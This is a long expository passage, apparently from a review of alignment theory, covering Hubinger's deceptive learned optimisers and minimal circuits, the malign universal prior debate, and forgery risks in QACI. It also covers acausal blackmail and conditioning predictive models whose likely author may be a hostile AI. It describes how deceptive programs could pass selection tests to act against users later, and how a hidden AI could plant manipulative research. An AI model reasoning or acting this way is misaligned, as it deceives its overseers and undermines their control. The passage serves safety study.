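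Variety in the tasks has a similar effect. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model in which a search has a total amount of selection effort $P$, measured in bits, to spend on $N$ tasks that each need a different strategy. It can tune the program's responses to each task in advance, or it can find a program that works out a strategy when it runs. If $f(x)$ is the cost of finding a program that does $x$ bits of this work for itself, the total effort that goes into each task is

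$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Advance tuning must be divided among all the tasks, while the program can apply all of $x$ to each task. If $P = 10{,}000$ and, for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$, then with 10 tasks the best value of $x$ is 5, and nearly all the effort is advance tuning. With 100 tasks it is 50, which is 40% of the effort on each task. With 200 tasks it is 100, and all the search effort goes into finding a good optimiser.

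The same work applies the argument more tentatively to real machine learning, which improves a model by small steps and can find an optimiser only if a path of gradual improvements leads to it. The terminal's search tries every program up to the winning length, including those that no sequence of small improvements would reach, so the argument applies more strongly to the sealed researcher than to any actual laboratory.

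An optimiser that passes her test may have the wrong objective by accident. If an agent learns to solve mazes in which every door is red, it may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its success in those mazes doesn't show which. Worse, the optimiser might have an objective unrelated to moral philosophy and reproduce the verdicts because it has worked out that the search discards programs that don't. Once she relies on its answers, it no longer has that reason to reproduce them.

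Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that the shortest program for a sufficiently complex task is likely to be adversarial. Given plenty of computing time, many short programs are powerful optimisers with very simple objectives. Many of these would benefit from being selected, for instance by getting a chance to act against the user later, so they would perform well in the selection test. Few simple objectives match what the user wants, so if one of these programs is selected, it probably has a different objective.

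The weak step is the claim that many of these programs would gain from being selected. To pass for this reason, a program must have an objective that extends beyond the test, and it must be able to infer that it is being tested and that someone will use the winner. A program that sees only mazes has little to infer this from. A program could infer much more from 10,000 questions written by people in a sealed simulation, some of them presumably about AI and the fate of the world outside, and a trillion steps would give it a long time to think about them. The last step also needs care, because the schemers are competing with programs that have no objective and just apply a compact theory of what the group believes. Which kind of program is shorter depends on whether human moral judgement has a compact theory, which nobody knows.

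### Whether the smallest program can be hostile

A search that penalised unnecessary computation might avoid programs that reason about whether to cooperate, since that reasoning is not part of the task. Selecting for short source code does not guarantee this, because a ten-line program can run for a trillion steps. A better measure is the size of a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates through which signals pass once, without loops. Every operation in a circuit needs a gate, so the smallest circuit for a task contains no computation that the task does not need.

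In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an earlier name for a hostile learned optimiser. He was fairly convinced that daemons are a real danger when prediction favours the shortest programs, as the universal prior does, and intuitively attributed this to "too much compute". But he suspected that selecting purely for efficiency would remove them.

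The smallest circuit for predicting someone's behaviour cannot contain an agent that predicts well only because it has concluded that it should. Such a circuit would use some of its gates to reach that conclusion. Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit that predicts just as well, and in which the agent can never decide otherwise.

This argument is hard to turn into a proof because nobody has an exact definition of a daemon, and the gates that produce its scheming might be thoroughly entangled with those that produce the predictions. In the worst case, the circuit is cryptographically scrambled, and no efficient procedure could turn it into the smaller, harmless one. That possibility rules out most of the obvious proofs, but it does not make the claim false. The scrambling is also less of an obstacle for someone with the terminal, who can find the smallest circuit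 by trying all circuits in order of size.

Hubinger replied that even the smallest circuit can be deceptive, because it may have to learn. In one such task, each input is a new set of labelled pictures, and the circuit has to label one more. If there are enough different sets, storing an answer for each would take more gates than a general learning procedure, so the smallest circuit contains the procedure. Selecting for small circuits keeps that procedure small, but not necessarily the rules it finds. Fast learning procedures probably favour simple rules, and if the simplest rule for even one set is deceptive, the smallest circuit will run it.

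One commenter objected that the smallest circuit should not need to search for a rule when it could have the right rule wired in, perhaps with branches that identify the task and apply the best method. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where a table of stored answers is unlikely to beat walking downhill. The commenter accepted that a table would fail on an infinite set of inputs, but still expected good direct methods to beat general learning. Another reader noticed that the formal proof does not depend on what deception is, so it would work equally well for any other property. On that reading, Hubinger showed that a question about one task is equivalent to a question about many tasks, without answering either question.

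The reply does show that small size is not enough of a guarantee if learning procedures can produce schemers. Whether they can is the original question again, now applied to learning procedures inside the circuit. The answer may make little practical difference to real developers. A summary of Hubinger's later views, *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, accepts that deceptive models use more computation than honest ones but argues that a bias towards low computation would make models uncompetitive. The sealed researcher has no competitors, so she could use that bias. But she needs help with arguments that nobody has thought of yet, and a circuit that handles those is especially likely to contain a learning procedure.

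Some tasks require modelling a hostile agent, so the smallest circuit that performs them contains one. A commenter on Christiano's question imagined training a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The smallest accurate circuit may have to contain the opponent, and an opponent who knows which games are practice can play them differently so that the circuit's predictions mislead its user later. More generally, predicting people well may require something like human judgement, including motives. The researcher might then decide to simulate the people directly instead of training a predictor.

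### Simulated worlds and their inhabitants

Christiano expected that the person in the simulation might find colleagues by simulating worlds like Earth. She could specify simple physical laws, let chemistry and evolution run for billions of years, and have the terminal scan the result for writing. Most worlds would contain none, so she would have to run a great many and filter them for authors or ideas that looked useful. This makes the process another search, with whole worlds as the candidates.

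A search through programs may or may not select one that has goals, but a researcher who searches through simulated worlds is practically guaranteed to find beings with goals, because she is looking for people. Natural selection will have shaped their aims by a criterion unrelated to her project, and she will not have met any of them before she reads their work.

Such people could become a malign process without any ill will. Suppose some of them suspect that they live in a simulation run by someone who wants help with AI. They would have good reason to fear that their world will stop once the reader has what she wants. An AI outside the simulation could keep their world running indefinitely if it had the right goal, so they would write otherwise excellent work that gently steers the reader towards giving an AI that goal. Many decent people would do the same to save everyone they knew.

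The simulated civilisations would have to guess all this, since nobody has told them. But the researcher is looking for civilisations that are good at reasoning about AI, simulations and other minds, and those are best placed to guess. They would then only have to write something that a reader like her would choose.

The filter can make a rare problem common. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one useful world in a million the inhabitants write for an outside reader. If this makes their world 1,000 times more likely to pass her filter, about 0.1% of the worlds she selects will have inhabitants who wrote for her. If it makes their world a million times more likely to pass, the share is about half. A stricter filter could make this worse, because she would be selecting for work that impresses her, and inhabitants who have thought carefully about how to impress her have an advantage over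 those who have only found the right answer.

The inhabitants may also have built their own AI. Any world advanced enough to help with alignment is probably advanced enough to build an unaligned AI, and she cannot warn it. If it builds one before the terminal scans the world, the brilliant treatise she finds may be the AI's work, written after its makers lost control. She could stop each world earlier, at something like our nineteenth century, and extract a promising philosopher who has never heard of computers. The philosopher would be far less likely to try to manipulate the output file, but would need years of teaching before becoming a useful colleague.

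## Hostile hypotheses in the definition of the simulated researcher

A researcher who searches simulated worlds for colleagues chooses to do so and can be careful about it. Some proposals run a similar search before she exists, to specify who she is. If that search picks out something hostile, a malign process takes her place from the first moment of the simulation, and her caution offers no protection because she was never simulated.

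### Defining a person by a search

Because nobody can write out a working model of a human brain by hand, Christiano's definition uses the simplest model that fits recorded data about a real person. "Simplest" here roughly means the shortest program.

All the data come from the person's past, and she has never been in the room with the terminal. Two programs can therefore reproduce every measurement in the record and still behave differently once the terminal is on. One may be a faithful model of her brain. The other may compute another universe whose inhabitants have worked out what the record contains, reproduce it exactly, and then type whatever they want. A hostile hypothesis is a program that fits the data but lets somebody with other goals choose the later answers. The definition compares programs only by fit and length, so it selects the hostile one if it is shorter.

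The standard way to make the preference for short programs exact is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. A prior is a set of weights that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any data, and in the universal prior the weight halves with every extra bit of program length. The formula in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) amounts to

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i 2^{-K(i)}\,\sigma_i(x).$$

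Here $x$ is a string of data, $\sigma_i(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $i$ assigns to it, and $K(i)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $i$. The sum covers every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can compute, and some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. To predict the next bit, one compares $\xi$ for the data followed by a 1 with $\xi$ for the data followed by a 0. Hypotheses that assigned the data a low probability lose influence as the data come in.

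This method is attractive because it comes with a guarantee, which *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives in a few lines. Measured in bits, a predictor's loss is 1 if it gave the true outcome a probability of one half, and about 20 if it gave it one in a million. The weighted mixture never loses more than $K(i)$ bits beyond what hypothesis $i$ loses, however long the data run. If the true description of the world takes 1,000 bits, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more in total than a predictor that knew that description from the start.

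Suppose, with invented figures, that the honest description of the researcher takes 1,000 bits and a hostile one takes 980. The hostile description then starts with $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) times the weight. If both fit the record perfectly, the record doesn't change that ratio. A definition that takes the single shortest program selects the hostile one, and a definition that mixes all programs by weight gives the honest one about a millionth of the influence. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. If the honest description were 20 bits shorter instead, it would outweigh the hostile one by the same factor, so the dispute is about which description is shorter.

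### Why the hostile description might be shorter

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses a toy programming language to make it seem less absurd that a program containing a civilisation could be shorter than a program containing one brain. The language is like Python, except that every letter and digit outside quotation marks has to appear ten times in a row. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything in the toy language is to type exec once, with each letter repeated ten times, and put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks after it. If the designers of the toy language had built in a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all of the language's shortest programs would bypass it.

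A foreign universe could be such a detour. Xu lists several ways to predict what a person will type: simulate her and her surroundings, simulate the Earth, simulate our universe from its beginning, or simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. The universal prior favors short programs, regardless of how long they take to run. A program that simulates a universe from a simple initial state may therefore be favored over one that simulates a single room, because the second program would have to list the room's many details.

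Christiano set out the argument in a 2016 post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, and Xu expanded it. It starts from the claim that very short programs can produce worlds with agents in them. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. Xu guesses that the rules take about 4 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life takes about 8, and an instruction for reading data out of the grid takes about 2. The 8-byte figure is especially uncertain, because nobody has found a pattern of that size that evolves intelligence. Allowing for error, Xu estimates the total at between 10 and 1,000 bytes.

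The argument then supposes that some of these agents study their own physics, find that it is very simple, and realise that anybody who uses the universal prior gives their world substantial weight. If they care about other universes, this gives them a way to influence what happens there. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, quotes a passage by Christiano in which the agents search other universes for places where someone is using the prior to make an important decision. They pick among those places at random, favouring the ones that matter most to them, and reproduce the data that the decision-maker there has seen.

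Hostile hypotheses match the data until a false prediction would be useful. Xu argues that a program that behaves well and then turns need not be longer than one that always behaves well, because the turn is not written in the program. The program contains only the physics of the foreign world, and the inhabitants of that world think of the plan themselves.

The inhabitants also save length by considering only data that feed important decisions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a program could read data from $10^{60}$ places in our universe, and that a billion of them feed important decisions. An honest program must specify which place it reads, which takes about 199 bits. The inhabitants ignore places such as the insides of stars and random clouds of dust, so they need only about 30 bits to pick one of the billion that remain. This leaves the hostile hypothesis 169 bits for describing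 its own universe. Xu estimates a related saving from the agents' attention to important decisions and to versions of the prior that favour them. Xu's guesses multiply to a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits.

The relative weight of two hypotheses depends on the absolute difference in their lengths. Ten extra bytes divide a hypothesis's weight by about $10^{24}$, even though they are only a thousandth of a percent of a megabyte. This makes one of Xu's comparisons less convincing. Xu notes that it might take a megabyte to specify that someone is using the prior for an important decision, which makes the extra length needed to specify a foreign civilisation seem trivial.

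This argument applies especially strongly to a sealed research simulation. The simulation's output becomes the goal of a powerful AI, which is about as important as a decision can be, and Xu specifically warns that a utility function built with the universal prior would probably represent the wishes of some simulated universe. The timing also favors the attackers. In ordinary prediction, they have to choose when to turn hostile, and new data may expose them afterwards. Here the data end when the designers finish the definition, and nothing ever checks what the program does in the room.

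### Whether the agents could control the output

In *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen (2021) argues that even a very clever civilisation inside a hypothesis may not know what its universe outputs. Cohen models each hypothesis as a machine with working memory and a separate write-only output tape. The civilisation lives in the working memory, and nothing its members can observe depends on the output. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely one writes a 0, so Cohen concludes that the inhabitants could do little more than guess. They might also think it suicidal to make the output wrong on purpose if they believed that somebody was simulating them only while it stayed right.

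Christiano answered with a story about our distant descendants. They discover that their physics corresponds to a tiny machine of a kind that other civilisations use to define universal priors. They can't tell how the machine's output works, so they run unprecedented high-energy experiments, arrange star-sized clumps of matter in patterns and set up a quadrillion cameras, all at once. They never learn whether any of it succeeds. These attempts don't have to succeed often, because the honest hypothesis has the same difficulty. Simple physics doesn't specify that the output should be the magnetisation of one patch of one hard drive. A rule that selects that patch is just as arbitrary as a rule that reads off a giant beacon.

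The symmetry between 0 and 1 also matters less than it seems. The civilisation would send the whole record the decision-maker has already seen, followed by the bit it wants her to expect next. A machine that swaps 0 and 1 would print the record inverted, so it would already have been ruled out for not matching the real data. Any machine that matches the data therefore prints the final bit the right way round. As for suicide, Christiano pointed out that nobody is running these machines. The outer AI only reasons about them, so nothing would be switched off if it lost interest in them.

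When pressed for numbers, Cohen estimated how many bits a hostile hypothesis would need for each part of the story, and compared the total with that of a harmless, agent-free program that looks for data that matter to important decision-makers.

| What the description has to supply | Bits |
|---|---|
| A world in which agents evolve | 18 |
| An output that has not started before they appear | 18 |
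| A correct guess about how to control it | 40 |
| A decision to reproduce data from important places | 15 |
| A decision to turn on the user | 5 |
| **Total for the hostile hypothesis** | **96** |
| **Direct search for important data, without agents** | **30** |

On these figures, the harmless program has about $7 \times 10^{19}$ times the weight. Christiano replied that if a program can search worlds for important decision-makers, an even shorter one can probably search them for signals that somebody built to attract attention. Cohen then reduced the 40 bits to 25 and guessed that the two searches would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Together, the last two agent rows imply that only one civilisation in a million would try, which Christiano found surprisingly low but not totally indefensible.

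These estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter. Cohen thought there was about a 50% chance that another hour's work would put the 40-bit figure somewhere between 18 and 150 bits, and a difference of just 20 bits is a factor of about a million. The exchange did remove the simplest objection, that agents inside a computation can't influence its output.

### Whether they would bother

Reproducing our history well enough to match a brain scan would take enormous computing power, which the inhabitants could use for things they value at home. Christiano suggested they could reduce the expected computation by acting on the plan at random, say 1% of the time, which would lower the weight of their hypothesis by about 7 bits. Cohen objected that this reduces the expected benefit too, like buying a 1% chance of getting a pair of shoes because the shoes are too expensive. But a hypothesis's influence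 over a prediction isn't proportional to its weight. If the hostile hypothesis outweighs the honest one by 1,000 to 1, halving its weight only reduces its share from 99.9% to 99.8%.

Xu doubts that rival civilisations with opposite aims would cancel each other out, because a hypothesis's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe could dominate any given decision. A hundred equal rivals could also agree to each act with a 1% chance, to avoid wasting effort against one another.

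A more basic doubt is whether any civilisation would want to influence universes it can never visit. Christiano named motivation as his main uncertainty about the whole argument. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) lists what the attacking universe needs: simple physics, intelligent life that evolves fairly early, plenty of computing power, and inhabitants who care very much about influencing such universes. Wyeth suspects that caring about this may be a philosophical mistake, which civilisations old enough to carry out the plan may be wise enough to avoid.

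Wyeth had earlier rejected the argument because the universal prior is a correct way to reason, so if it gives serious weight to hostile simulators, we should too. Wyeth changed this view after noticing that the prior doesn't assume the predictor is part of the world it predicts. It allows for data from anywhere at all, so it gives a low probability to the data coming from a sensor attached to a decision-maker. A hypothesis in which somebody singled out that decision-maker explains this unlikely source. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is inside it, so we should find the source much less surprising. Wyeth compares the result to a person who concludes, from being a thinking thing and not a rock, that there is a God who takes a personal interest in thinking things. Wyeth came to accept the argument as logically possible, but still guessed that the prior probably isn't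 malign in practice.

The attack would also be pointless if everybody who understands the danger refused to use the universal prior for important decisions, because nobody would then have a reason to corrupt it. Xu notes that this fails as soon as some universe uses the prior anyway, and designers would be using it if they built a sealed simulation around it. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant suggested that an agent could refuse to do what hostile simulators want, so that they would gain nothing by simulating it. Another replied that an agent has to consult its beliefs to decide anything, and that a hostile hypothesis would look to it like any other belief about the world. The difficulty is even plainer with a fixed definition of the researcher, because at that stage a formula picks the shortest program and no agent is deciding anything.

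### Whether they could predict the predictor

Nostalgebraist raised a different problem, arguing that agents living inside a program can influence the universal prior but can't reason about it well enough to benefit. No program can compute the prior, so the agents can't compute what somebody who used it would conclude. They could study a computable approximation, but anyone who makes one for practical use will favour fast programs. This will exclude slow foreign universes, so the agents in them can't influence the approximation.

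The underlying mathematics is old. As Sterkenburg explains, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any such predictor, one can write a program that works out which bit the predictor thinks no more likely than the other and then prints that bit, forever. The universal prior escapes this trap only by being uncomputable. (Sterkenburg also questions how universal it is, since it assumes that nature follows computable rules.)

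Most replies to nostalgebraist accepted that the agents would have to approximate, but disputed how much harm this would do. One respondent pointed to chess programs, which play well even when they model their opponent's deeper thinking very crudely. Another described people who each know different facts about a pyramid and must find its volume. A competent geometer can tell which of the others will succeed from the facts they hold, without modelling their minds. Nostalgebraist answered that some idealised models go badly wrong if the idealisation is even slightly false, such as a theory of air flow that leaves out the thin layer of air next to a wing. The same might be true of an approximation that contains agents who use a rougher approximation, and so on. Reflective oracles, a mathematical tool for such loops, avoid contradiction by giving answers in probabilities. But one participant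 suspected that any message sent through such a system would come out as random noise, and nobody in the exchange produced a formal model that settled the question.

This objection is weaker here than against the idea that foreign agents manipulate ordinary decisions. It is strong against that idea because nobody makes ordinary decisions with the universal prior, but Christiano's definition needs no approximation, since nobody has to run it. The agents don't have to calculate the prior either. They need to know that the definition exists, what record it contains, and that a powerful AI will adopt whatever follows the record. To learn this, they need to simulate our history up to the day the designers write the definition, which is computable if our physics is. They don't need to simulate anyone simulating them.

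### Limits on running time

If the problem comes from short programs that run for a very long time, an obvious remedy is to penalize running time. The speed prior does this by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the time adds one bit. Suppose the 1,000-bit honest description runs for $10^{20}$ steps and the 980-bit hostile one for $10^{60}$. The penalties are about 66 and 199 bits, which bring the totals to about 1,066 bits for the honest description and 1,179 for the hostile one, so the speed prior strongly favors the honest one.

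A logarithmic penalty on running time adds only 664 bits, the equivalent of 83 characters of text, to a foreign universe that runs for $10^{200}$ steps. The honest description may have to list a great deal of detail about one brain, because growing the brain from the beginning of the universe would now take too much computation. If this detail adds even a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, the slow foreign universe is favored again.

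A strict limit does more to exclude foreign universes. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant favoured a version of the universal prior that limits program length and running time, as computable versions of AIXI do, and keeps a similar guarantee about total error. Critics answered that a limit tight enough to exclude foreign universes will usually exclude our own too, since simulating our universe is a very inefficient way to calculate anything. The leading hypothesis would then be a quick, clever program for making predictions, which might be a learned optimiser with a goal of its own. In that case, the designers would have replaced the danger from distant civilisations with one from the prediction program itself, which may be easier to study.

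The researcher Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, argued that the problem can arise in a reasoner that prefers simple explanations, treats its hypotheses as being directly about its own observations, and is clever enough to estimate what other universes contain. On this account, the universal prior is not really the cause. In Kosoy's example, wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it is the summoned one and not a milkmaid or a clump of water. It calculates that many simple universes contain civilisations with a motive to simulate exactly its point of view, decides that it is probably in such a simulation, and starts serving the simulators. Kosoy thought that a robust defence would have to change how the reasoner frames its hypotheses, so that it starts with a description of the whole world and then locates itself in it. On that view, a time limit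 protects an AI mainly by keeping it too weak to reason as the summoned being does.

### Whether more data would help

The designers could record more about the researcher, such as years of brain data and everything she has written. This helps against hostile hypotheses whose predictions are slightly inexact. If the honest description predicts each bit with certainty and the hostile one gives the right bit a probability of 99.9%, the hostile one loses about 0.0014 bits on each bit, and its 20-bit lead is gone after roughly 14,000 bits of data. But more data of the same kind does not help against a hostile hypothesis that contains an exact simulation of our world.

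The guarantee about total error doesn't protect the honest researcher either. If the honest description is 1,000 bits long, the guarantee allows 1,000 bits of extra loss. Giving the right answer a one-in-a-million chance adds about 20 bits of loss, so the predictor could make this error up to fifty times without breaking the guarantee, and the attackers need it to happen only once.

Wyeth made a subtler case that hostile hypotheses lose weight over time. Foreign agents would interfere at important moments, and moments that are easy to describe as important must become rarer as history goes on, since there are only so many short descriptions. Every such moment that passes without interference is evidence that nobody will interfere. Wyeth conceded that this evidence builds up very slowly. Wei Dai, whose reply Wyeth quotes, argued that it may not build up at all, because simulators can abandon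 each world after interfering with it and reuse the computing power to start again from an untouched copy. This would keep the number of simulations still awaiting interference constant.

Another way to use data is to ask for more when hypotheses disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that imitates a person in this way. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the person might take, and with the leftover probability it asks the person what to do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes the rule for keeping hypotheses: the learner keeps one if its weight is at least some fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all hypotheses that are at least as likely. If the learner has kept the honest hypothesis when a hostile one starts making malign predictions, the two disagree, and the learner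 asks for help.

In the 20-bit example the honest hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight, so $\alpha$ would have to be a millionth or less to keep it. A setting that low also keeps many eccentric hypotheses, which may disagree so often that the learner asks about everything. Kosoy made a similar point about an AI that halts whenever its motives conflict. If it halts for every tiny conflict, it never acts, but if it tolerates small ones, it won't halt when a hostile hypothesis has an overwhelming lead. In the sealed simulation there is also nobody to ask, because the definition takes no input after it starts, and the real person has never been in the room and so cannot supply an example of what she would do there.

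### Misidentifying the user in QACI

QACI contains no model of a brain, but its definition has to find the user's question file among all possible worlds, so the problem becomes imitation of the file rather than of a person. The file is a large piece of random data, several gigabytes in Leake's example, which makes it unlikely to appear anywhere else. The search has to find a program that extracts the file from the state of a world, and it favours short, fast programs.

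Leake distinguishes two ways the search can pick the wrong location. In a naive mislocation, the file appears somewhere by chance, and whatever follows it is meaningless. Leake hopes these cases will matter little, because the formula averages the scoring functions from all candidate locations, and random ones should push in no particular direction. In an adversarial mislocation, something has put the file there on purpose, followed by its own answer. Leake expects such forgeries to come mostly from alien superintelligences and from AIs built on Earth, possibly including AIs that QACI itself creates. These would not average out, because each forger would push the score towards what it wanted, and a forger with most of the weight in the average would decide the result.

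Leake and Persson's published mathematics includes several obstacles to forgery. It weights each moment in a world by the inverse square of the number of steps needed to reach it, so later moments count for less. In the terms used above, this is a penalty of two bits for every doubling of the time, so it has the strengths and weaknesses of the speed prior. Each genuine answer also carries a signature that the designers can compute but the outer AI cannot, perhaps because computing it requires a quantum computer. The signature should stop the AI, or a short extraction program, from making up answers, but it is less useful against an alien civilisation that also has quantum computers.

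One of Leake's unresolved worries involves quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a random quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. An alien AI could therefore generate a random file of the right length and be certain that it matches the designers' file exactly in some branch. This would happen in only a tiny share of branches, but if the designers also used quantum randomness to make their file, they got this particular file in an equally small share of theirs. Making the file longer would then shrink both shares equally, and an alien AI that filled its universe with attempts might have the advantage. Leake is unsure whether this works and asks for help from someone who knows more physics.

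Leake's first hope for the forgeries that get through is that the user will come up with a good decision theory during the intervals, one that removes the need to worry about hostile aliens. This is somewhat circular, since a forger who has captured most of the weight also has most of the control over which decision theory the AI ends up using. The other hope is to replace simple averaging with a bargaining rule. Leake and Persson suggest one called Rose, which its inventor designed to make threats unprofitable, but they mark this part of the formula as undecided. Such a rule might keep forgers from getting their way by threatening outcomes that the other scoring functions rate as terrible. It doesn't identify which scoring function came from the real user, so the forged ones would still count in the bargaining.

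### Threats from distant agents

A distant agent might be able to influence the outer AI without impersonating anyone. If the agent can predict how the AI reasons, it can resolve to do something in the agent's own universe that the AI would hate, unless the AI gives it what it wants. No message has to pass between them, because the AI can work out that such an agent probably exists. The AI would then have a reason to act against its goal, even though that goal would be exactly what the designers intended.

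In 2013 a participant in an online discussion said they had a new argument of this general type against Christiano's proposal, and that Christiano agreed it was serious. The forum discouraged talk of such threats, so the participant didn't spell the argument out, and much of the discussion relied on hints. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that blackmail could let a remote attacker take control of an AI whose designers had not prepared for it. But he said the problem would affect any AI that takes account of how others predict its reasoning, and so wasn't specific to indirect normativity. It would affect even a more conventional AI if it met agents who could make believable commitments. The remedy would be an AI that stably refuses blackmail, so that nobody gains by trying it, but Yudkowsky said nobody yet knew how to describe one.

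If he was right, the danger is a reason not to launch a sealed simulation until somebody has solved the problem, but not a reason to prefer another way of giving an AI its goal. Another participant doubted that blackmail is distinct from hard bargaining. He or she thought the simulated researchers could deal with it, since they would notice anything that people outside could notice and would have far longer to think. On this view the outer AI is the weak point, because it has to act from its first day on guesses about what the researchers will conclude. It could lose a bargain with a distant agent before it had worked out their advice on bargaining.

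## Unaligned AI in predictions of what researchers would write

In Christiano's design, the outer AI has to predict from the start what the simulated researchers will conclude. Some authors propose relying on such a prediction alone. Nobody can run an exact simulation of a research institute, but companies already build models that predict text, and a good enough model could predict what an institute would write after ten years of work. People would then read the prediction and act on it. This method wouldn't require scanning a brain or defining a room with an unlimited computer. But the model has to infer something about who wrote the text it is predicting, and the most likely author may be an unaligned AI.

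### How conditioning works

Conditioning a predictive model means having it predict what would follow if a stated observation were true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as predicting the output of a camera, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into web pages and then into training data. To predict this output well, the model needs some representation of the world in front of the camera. A prompt conditions the model on a certain text having come through the camera. The model infers what sort of world would most probably have produced that text and predicts what comes next in that world.

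The model can infer past events from future ones, as well as the reverse. If somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. The inference also depends on what other information the model has. If a model with little information about Evan Hubinger is given the fact that he is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he wants to be near his family. If it also has the information that he grew up there, it would infer another cause, such as an earthquake.

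The people who write the prompt therefore choose the observation but not how the model explains it. They can specify that a page announces a solution and that forty experts have endorsed it, but they can't specify that the solution is right.

Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, wrote an especially ambitious prompt. It describes a world that bans research on more capable machine learning in 2000, treats any chip with more than 10,000 transistors as a controlled substance, and spends 2% of its income on alignment. After 2,000 years of this, in the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook on aligning superhuman AI, and others spend a century checking its proofs. The prompt stops where the textbook would begin. A prompt of a few paragraphs thus replaces the sealed simulation.

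Pure predictors are appealing partly because they have no preferences of their own. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) suggests that this may make them safer than ordinary optimisers, since they only return worlds that satisfy a condition. The risk arises because they weight those worlds by how likely they are.

### A solution dated next year

Suppose the designers want something more modest than a book from the year 4000. They give the model the web address of a respected research forum, a date next year and the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and ask it to continue the text.

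The model predicts what a page with this title would contain, and most such pages will not contain a solution. When Hubinger and colleagues gave only the title to a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, it generated text saying that there is no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it generated text announcing a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at one.

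A model that has only seen text from the past may also mistake a page dated next year for fiction. Another version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though the effect was erratic, and the same article could be judged inauthentic with the date 2050 but authentic with 2100. Developers might fix this by training a model on text that always includes its true date and web address.

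The designers add evidence to rule out jokes and surveys: the page did not go up on 1 April, it is still there a month later, other researchers have published detailed analyses of it, and several well-known ones have signed statements that the solution works. The model's prediction now depends on what could explain all of this evidence. People may have solved the problem within the year. They may have made a mistake that fooled every reviewer, in which case the designers will get a poor theory. Or an AI may have written the page and arranged the other evidence.

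An AI author might be friendly, but a hostile AI that had quietly taken over would have a motive to write such a page. It could work out that people in other possible worlds, including worlds where it does not exist, will ask predictive models for this sort of text and build what the text recommends. Lucassen and Hubinger (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, imagine an AI that makes the humans under its control do a thousand years of fake alignment research for this purpose, because this would take a tiny share of the resources of an AI that owns whole galaxies. If the model's prediction rests on an explanation like this, its output is its best guess at what a hostile AI would write to manipulate readers.

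### Why difficult requests favour an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues mainly argue that the less likely people are to produce an output, the more likely the model is to attribute it to an AI. In their example, an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was probably played by great human masters, but by 2022 a strong enough game was almost certainly played by a machine.

GPT-3.5 showed a faint version of this in an essay on the future of AI, which ended with a statement that an AI had written it. When the question of authorship came directly after the title, the model's output named a person called Sophia. The model may have predicted an AI author because the body of the essay resembled an AI's work, although its later training may also have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

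Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Each explanation gets a weight equal to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives people a 1 in 10,000 chance of publishing a full solution next year. It also gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hidden hostile AI, which would publish such a text one time in five. The odds of a hostile source against a human one are then

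$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.2}{0.0001} = \frac{0.0002}{0.0001} = 2.$$

The hostile source is twice as likely, so if these are the only two explanations, the model writes as a hostile AI about two times in three. Nothing in the prompt mentioned a takeover, and beforehand the model thought one very improbable. It simply thought human success more improbable still. With the same hidden AI, an easier request would be much safer:

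| Chance that people produce the text | Share of predictions with a hostile author |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.5% |

The evidence that ruled out jokes can also make a hostile AI more likely. If only half of genuine solutions would receive all those signed statements within the year, while a hostile AI would always obtain them, the odds of a hostile AI against a genuine solution rise from 2:1 to 4:1.

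The least certain figure is the one in five. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the hidden AI can foresee what the designers will ask for and bring it about almost every time, which would make the odds ten to one in favor of a hostile AI author. Jermyn noted in a comment on their post that the conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. If the hidden AI would produce a matching text only one time in 5,000, a human author becomes 500 times as likely as the hostile AI.

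An arbitrary detail such as the exact title doesn't help much here, because human authors are no more likely than the AI to come up with it. It matters whether the AI can guess better than chance what the designers want to read, and it probably could if it had read their published plans, which are fairly detailed.

The model assigns all these probabilities, and the designers may not know them. They might write a prompt that seems ordinary to them but is very improbable under a model with a more accurate picture of world politics than theirs.

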